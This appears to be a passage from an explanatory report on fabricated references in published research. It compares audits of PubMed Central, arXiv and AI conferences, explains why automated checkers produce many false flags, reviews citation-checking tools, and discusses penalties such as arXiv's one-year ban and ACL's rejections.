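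CIDRAP also reports that fabrication was 57% more common in review articles than in other papers, at 16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000 papers. These figures are probably counts of affected papers, not of fabricated references, because the overall averages were 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Reviews cite many more works than most papers do, so a reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated than one in another paper.

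### One archive, two totals

Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as Topaz's team found in more than three years. The table converts both results to the same units. It uses the last quarter of 2025 for Topaz's team, which makes the gap look slightly smaller than it was because the rate was still rising after August.

| PubMed Central | Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 | Topaz's team, late 2025 |
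|---|---|---|
| Invented per 10,000 references | 27 | 1.3 |
| Invented per 10,000 papers | up to 1,400 | 51 |
| Invented per month | 8,140 | about 340 |

The definitions explain little of this, because both teams counted references whose titles matched no publication. The teams differed more in which references they checked. An article that doesn't exist has no PMID, so a reference to it could enter the *Lancet* audit only if it carried another article's number. The audit would skip the invented reference to Harlow and Lindqvist unless it came with a PMID such as Harlow and Petrov's.

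Authors rarely type PMIDs into their reference lists. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers or the archive add most of them later by automatic matching. If so, most invented references would get no PMID, and the audit would catch only those that the software had matched to the wrong article.

The 23% of references without a PMID could explain the whole gap. There are roughly 760,000 of them a month, so about 1% would have to be invented to account for the missing 7,800. That is plausible, but nobody has checked them.

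Topaz's team also designed their filters to avoid false accusations. In a validation sample of 500 records, the system was right 91% of the time. But Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the team didn't measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system finds. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

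The higher estimate may be somewhat too high. Databases usually take time to add new articles, so references to recent work may be harder to match in 2025 papers than in older ones that the team checked years after publication. The students' searches suggest that this effect isn't large. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. An excess of 0.27% in lists of about 51 references would mean about 14 invented references per 100 papers, but the share of PubMed Central papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match rose by only 1.4 percentage points. The two figures may cover different periods.

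Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true number of invented references, because it doesn't depend on PMIDs. The *Lancet* count is better seen as a minimum, but it identifies particular references that a publisher can look up and correct.

### Untraceable references at conferences

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models in GHOSTCITE and also surveyed 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references, and sixteen assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand. Of these, 1,301 were real, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Among the invalid references, 136 led to a real paper but had wrong details, and 603 could not be traced.

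The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. The 2020–2024 average was 0.89%, so if the earlier causes continued at the same rate, they would explain about 130 of the roughly 235 affected papers in 2025, leaving about 105 unexplained. Xu and colleagues suspect that AI tools that write whole sections of a paper caused the increase, but they say the timing alone doesn't prove it.

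Their examples include errors with older causes. Sixteen papers cite AugMix, a well-known method, under the same wrong title, which the team traced to the "cite" button on a reviewing website. A security paper from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, cites a conference paper that isn't in that conference's proceedings.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, used a stricter rule and found hallucinated references only in the most recent volumes. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if some of its details were verifiably fabricated, and 30 of 464 candidates qualified. The field's SIGCSE conference had 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had a real title and the right venue, but every listed author was wrong. Xu's and Zhao's programs would both have accepted it because they compare only titles.

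Estimates also differ for NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The detection company GPTZero found 100 hallucinated references in 53 of 4,841 papers from 2025, or about 1%, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). GPTZero's staff confirmed each one. But *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an automated check by Russinovich and colleagues that found two or more probably fabricated references in about 5% of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and a security conference. The paper warns that such checks can give a real but poorly indexed reference the same score as an invented one, and Xu and colleagues' 1,301 false alarms show how often this can happen.

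### How 27% becomes 0.27%

ChatGPT-5 invented 7% of its references in the orthopaedic test, and GPT-5.3 invented 27% in the neurocritical care test. The audit with the higher rate found that only 0.27% of references in medical journals were invented. The rates differ mainly because the tests counted only references that ChatGPT supplied, while the audits counted every reference in every paper, most of which authors find in other ways.

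Suppose a paper has 50 references, and its authors took four of them from GPT-5.3. At a fabrication rate of 27%, about one of the four is invented, which is 2% of the list. If one paper in ten is written this way, and half of those authors check the references and remove the invented ones, about 0.1% of references across all papers are invented.

To produce a rate of 0.27%, authors would have to copy 1% of all references from a chatbot without checking if it invents 27% of what it supplies, or 4% if it invents 7%. The *Lancet* rate would require no more than 0.2%. Nobody has measured the real share. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 13 of 75 who use AI said they cite papers it suggests without reading them, but that doesn't show how many references they take from it.

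Most filtering of invented references must happen before submission, because later checks remove few of them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented ones remained after publication. On arXiv, where moderators screen submissions but don't audit the references, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got through screening. Of the 30 reviewers who answered Xu and colleagues' questions, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly.

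Both audits cite laboratory rates much higher than their own. The *Lancet* letter says that 30% to 69% of model-generated biomedical references are fabricated. Zhao and colleagues give a range from 19.9% (the Deakin result for GPT-4o) to 91.4% (Chelli and colleagues' result for Google's Bard). They describe such rates as an upper bound because the tests leave out authors, who might notice the fabrication.

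A rising rate of invented references in published papers therefore doesn't mean that chatbots are getting worse. The rate could rise even if each new model invents fewer references than the last, because more authors may be using chatbots or checking the references less carefully.

### Which chatbot wrote it

None of these audits can show how many of the invented references in published papers came from ChatGPT, because a printed reference doesn't indicate which program, if any, produced it. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare the two large audits and note that neither establishes the cause of any single reference. Paper mills and deliberate fraud are other possible causes.

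Language models are the most likely cause of the overall increase. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, arXiv fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (r = 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. But software that estimates AI use from an abstract's style is imperfect, and the correlation doesn't show which company's models were used.

Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the reason for the delay is unclear. Topaz's team attributes it to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, but that can't explain the same delay on arXiv, where papers appear without this wait. Zhao and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that collect references automatically. If so, web search made the problem in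 papers worse.

The known clues in a reference's text can help to show that it is invented, but not which chatbot invented it, because many models share them. Naser trained a program to recognise invented references from their text alone, and it still worked fairly well on references from a model that was not in its training data. Its main clue was that invented references list fewer authors than real ones, which Zhao and colleagues also found in published papers.

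Authors sometimes say which tool they used. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese article on recent retractions, describes a commentary on the ageing brain that *PNAS* withdrew in July 2026. The commentary's two authors said they had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PMIDs (PubMed article numbers) into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. Apparently the PMIDs were correct, and Copilot replaced the real articles with invented ones.

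### Papers that nobody corrected

When Topaz's team did their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. About 45 of the 2,810 had received a correction, a retraction or some other response. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and in many cases the publisher may not have known about the problem.

Editors and researchers also disagree about what a publisher should do. In a commentary published with the letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of leading medical journals, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything they sign. Topaz told Retraction Watch that he would retract a paper only if the invented references were central to its conclusions. He prefers a correction for one or two incidental ones, which he thinks are often honest mistakes. PLOS, a large open-access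 publisher, told the site that it doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, since misconduct requires intent.

Bauchner and Rivara's rule is simpler to apply and would give authors a strong reason to check their references. But it would remove sound studies over an invented reference that supports a minor remark in the introduction. Topaz's rule avoids this, though someone has to read each paper to decide how much depends on the invented source.

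Some retractions have followed. Besides the *PNAS* commentary, 李 and 梅 describe a paper on fertility in Hong Kong, withdrawn in December 2025, and a paper by an American high school student in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, withdrawn in May 2026. In the student's case, the journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review.

While a paper stays uncorrected, other authors can copy its references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent publications that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up such a title will get a result and may take it as proof that the article exists.

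## How invented references are caught

A program can look up 50 references in about a minute. It is harder to tell whether a reference the program can't find is invented, because databases lack many real publications and authors garble many real titles. The archive and conferences whose penalties are described below therefore have people check the references that a program flags.

### The steps of an automated check

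Suppose an editor receives a manuscript that cites Harlow and Petrov's article. A checking program first extracts the reference list and splits each entry into authors, year, title, journal and other fields. This step can introduce mistakes, for example when a PDF hyphenates a title in the middle of a word. Xu and colleagues' program uses a standard tool, GROBID, to extract and split the references. If the program's searches for an entry find nothing, a language model splits the entry again and the program repeats the searches.

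The second step is to search databases for the title. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool that requests the three closest records from Crossref. If the best one is a poor match or any detail differs, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, because Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older works. Some other tools also search PubMed.

The program then scores the match. In Naser's audit of ten models, the title counts for 60% of the score and the authors and year for 20% each. The title's score depends on the share of words the two titles have in common. The table applies this rule to three references, all with the right year, that a program might compare with Harlow and Petrov's article.

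| Reference | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact title, but by Moreau and Lindqvist | 80 | Confirmed |
| "Sleep and appetite of hospital nurses working night shifts", by Harlow and Petrov | 78 | Probable |
| "Night work and eating patterns among ward staff", by Harlow and Lindqvist | under 40 | Hallucinated |

Most readers would trust the second reference more than the first. CheckIfExist gives more weight to authors, because Abbonato considers wrong names a strong sign of AI fabrication. It would give the first reference 50 points, then deduct 20 for the mismatch and at least 10 for each unknown author, leaving at most 10.

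Finally, a person looks at the doubtful cases. One paper in Xu and colleagues' survey cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", a title that no database contains. An assistant eventually found the article, which had the same authors and conference but a much longer title with the abbreviations spelled out.

### What to compare

Clicking on the DOI is the quickest check, but the DOI of an invented reference often opens an unrelated article, as in the Deakin study. The checker therefore also has to compare the title and authors on the page with those in the reference.

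*HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics papers, has human checkers look for each cited work by its link, DOI, page numbers or venue, and otherwise search for the title. They count a reference as invented if they find nothing, or if the closest work differs in at least two key details, such as the title and the authors. By this rule, the reference to Harlow and Lindqvist is invented, but the one to Moreau and Lindqvist is not, because only its authors are wrong. The rule is deliberately lenient to avoid false accusations, so it misses some invented references.

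A Google Scholar entry doesn't prove that a paper exists either, since the entry may be based only on other papers' citations. Xu and colleagues found such an entry for an article on detecting tampered computer chips. The volume and page numbers given for the article don't match the journal's records for that year. Opening the journal issue settles such cases.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* suggests that checking a reference's author, venue and year should reveal when a model has confused two papers, because it usually gets all three wrong together. But the models in that study already had the correct title. An invented reference can pair a made-up title with someone who did publish in that journal that year, so a checker must compare the title too.

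### Why most flags are false

Suppose a checker catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. The table shows how it would perform on references in published papers, of which about 0.3% are invented (the higher of the two large estimates), and on a chatbot's list in which 20% are invented.

| | Published papers | Chatbot's list |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
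| Invented | 3,000 | 200 |
| Invented and flagged | 2,850 | 190 |
| Real but flagged | 9,970 | 8 |
| All flags | 12,820 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 96% |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but published papers contain 332 real references for every invented one. Wrongly flagging even 1% of the real references would produce more than three times as many false flags as there are invented references. For half its flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag no more than about 0.29% of real references.

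Xu and colleagues' survey of conference papers shows the same effect. Their program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand references, yet only 29% of its flags were correct. Sixteen assistants sorted the flags, and at their pace, sorting 12,820 would take about five months.

Searching for the flagged references in a second database reduces false alarms. If the second search clears 90% of the real references that were wrongly flagged, but also clears 5% of the invented ones, 73% of the references still flagged are invented. This works only if the second database contains the publications missing from the first.

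False alarms also add up within a paper. If each real reference has a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a paper with 50 references, all real, has about a 40% chance of at least one flag. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would reject about 40% of such papers.

### How well the 2026 tools work

For *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a checker that combines web searches with language models. They tested it, GPTZero's detector and several general models on references from real manuscripts, 467 of them fake and 2,889 real.

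| Checker | Fake references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) |

In a test where 14% of the references were fake, three-quarters of CiteAudit's flags were correct. If only 0.3% were fake and its error rates stayed the same, about 5% of its flags would be correct. The test also counted real papers cited with the wrong authors or venue as fake, so CiteAudit's 95% detection rate covers more than invented references.

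Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on 3,586 real references taken from clean database entries, and it flagged none of them. When the references came from manuscripts, it flagged almost half of the real ones. A checker's results on clean entries are therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a manuscript's reference list.

Looking up a reference is more reliable than asking a chatbot whether it exists. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them invalid, with the search setting on. The models judged 38% correctly on average, which is worse than guessing, and GPT-5 got 36 right. The best model, ERNIE, got 56 right by calling nearly everything invalid. As in the researchers' main test, the models may not have searched even though the setting was on.

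Abbonato doesn't report how accurate CheckIfExist is, but Badalova and Mayr tested it and four other free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 had problems, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors and works that Badalova and Mayr couldn't find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
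| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, and one contained 26 of the 33 problems, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test. But every tool flagged more than a quarter of the real references. An author who runs CheckIfExist on a list of 50 references might have to recheck about half of them by hand, which is tolerable, but a publisher could not do that for thousands of manuscripts.

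### Fetching the record instead of writing it

Another approach is to fetch the reference instead of having the model write it. The BibTeX study tested clibib, a small program that takes a DOI or similar identifier and returns the record that the publisher deposited. The study's three models first wrote entries for the 931 papers, then received the fetched records with instructions to replace their own details if the titles matched. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and fewer than 1% of the correct details became wrong.

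The test's design probably explains some of this gain. The researchers' program looked up each paper by its known web address or DOI, which someone with a doubtful reference may not have. When GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves in another version, about 70% of their entries were fully correct. The researchers credit the first version's better result to separating the search from the revision, but supplying the right address could explain much of it. They also built the answer key partly with clibib, so the fetched records were likely to match it.

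All 931 papers in the study exist, so it didn't test the method on invented references. If clibib finds nothing, the model keeps its own version, so an invented entry would stay in. A failed lookup could instead be treated as a warning that the reference is invented, but when the models did the lookups themselves, 11% of lookups for these real papers failed.

Academic search tools such as Consensus, Elicit and Undermind retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify the citations. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references and found that these tools almost never invent one. The tools still copy small errors from their databases and sometimes cite real papers for claims the papers don't support.

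### Agreement and repetition

Naser's audit offers two ways to filter a chatbot's references without a database. One is to ask several models the same question. Only 16.5% of the titles given by a single model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. The other is to ask one model three times and keep the references that recur. Only 28.6% of the references that came up once were real, compared with 88.9% of those that came up more than once.

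Both methods work because a model tends to repeat real references across attempts, while the ones it invents vary. The gains may be smaller in practice. If Naser's figures include prompts that supplied a list of candidate papers, many real papers recurred simply because they were on the list.

Both filters also discard real references. In Xu and colleagues' test, the references that recurred most often across repeated requests were to well-known papers, so a repetition filter could remove real references to less famous ones. Some invented references would also get through, since a model can repeat the same invention. Agreement between closely related models is weaker evidence that a reference is real, because such models tend to have learned the same papers. Of all the titles that GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano gave, 54% came from both. Neither filter catches a wrong page number in a reference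 to a real paper.

Naser's third method, the program that judges a reference by its text alone, was right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for calling every reference real. He suggests using it to reduce the number of database searches, not to replace them.

A cruder text search can also work. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles by searching reference lists for entries that named both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors.

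### What authors risk

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's computer science section, says in a statement reproduced by FlowingData (2026) that authors are responsible for a paper's entire contents, however they produced them. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what a language model wrote. His examples of such evidence, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the chatbot.

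arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers, CERN Courier (2026) reports. A moderator must flag the violation and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report. After the year-long ban ends, authors can post papers on arXiv only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes research integrity experts who support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

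Conferences mostly desk-reject papers with fabricated references, which means the chairs turn them down without a full review. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) takes test data from 647 submissions that ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, desk-rejected for this reason.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers that its 2026 conference had already accepted. According to its statement, an automated system flagged possible problems, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the references didn't exist. Unlike arXiv, ACL doesn't require evidence of AI use, because an invented reference violates its ethics policy whether a person or a program wrote it. ACL later said that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

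EMNLP, another language-processing conference, has had GPTZero check every reference in its 2026 submissions, with senior committee members reviewing the flags. According to GPTZero, a single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection, and all the paper's authors may be barred from submitting in 2026 and 2027. The human review is important because GPTZero wrongly flagged 47% of the real references in Shi and colleagues' test. A reference can also be unverifiable without being invented, since a reviewer may be unable to find a genuine report with restricted access.

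NeurIPS was more lenient about the 53 accepted papers in which GPTZero had found invented references. Its board said it was monitoring developments. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, takes this as a sign that the board doesn't know what to do.

Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with questionable references back to their authors. It usually rejects a manuscript if questionable references make up more than a small proportion of the total or seriously affect the paper's integrity. PLOS said it was exploring automatic screening across its journals. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, IEEE and Sage didn't reply before Retraction Watch published its article.

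### Whether one invented reference should be enough

Dietterich defends a strict rule by arguing that readers can't trust anything in a paper whose authors didn't check the AI's output. Anyone who tried to read an invented source would have discovered that it didn't exist. A strict rule also gives authors a reason to check, and Bauchner and Rivara make the same argument for retraction.

Carelessness with references doesn't show that the research is careless. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of researchers admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them, and many of them may still run sound experiments. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, agrees with Topaz that retraction should depend on the invented reference's role in the study. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University considers invented references the easy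 part of the problem. He worries more about AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, which a rule against invented references doesn't cover.

In a comment on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), Minas Karamanis supports arXiv's policy but doubts that it will be applied uniformly, because the phrase "other signs of careless AI use" is vague. Penalizing all authors may also be unfair to co-authors who had nothing to do with the reference list, though arXiv and ACL would answer that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for it.

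Penalising a single invented reference is easiest to justify before publication, because a rejected author can correct the list and resubmit the paper, losing some time but no research results. A retraction can remove sound findings from the literature, and a ban of a year or more affects work unrelated to the faulty reference. Those penalties should require stronger evidence of what the authors did than one failed search.
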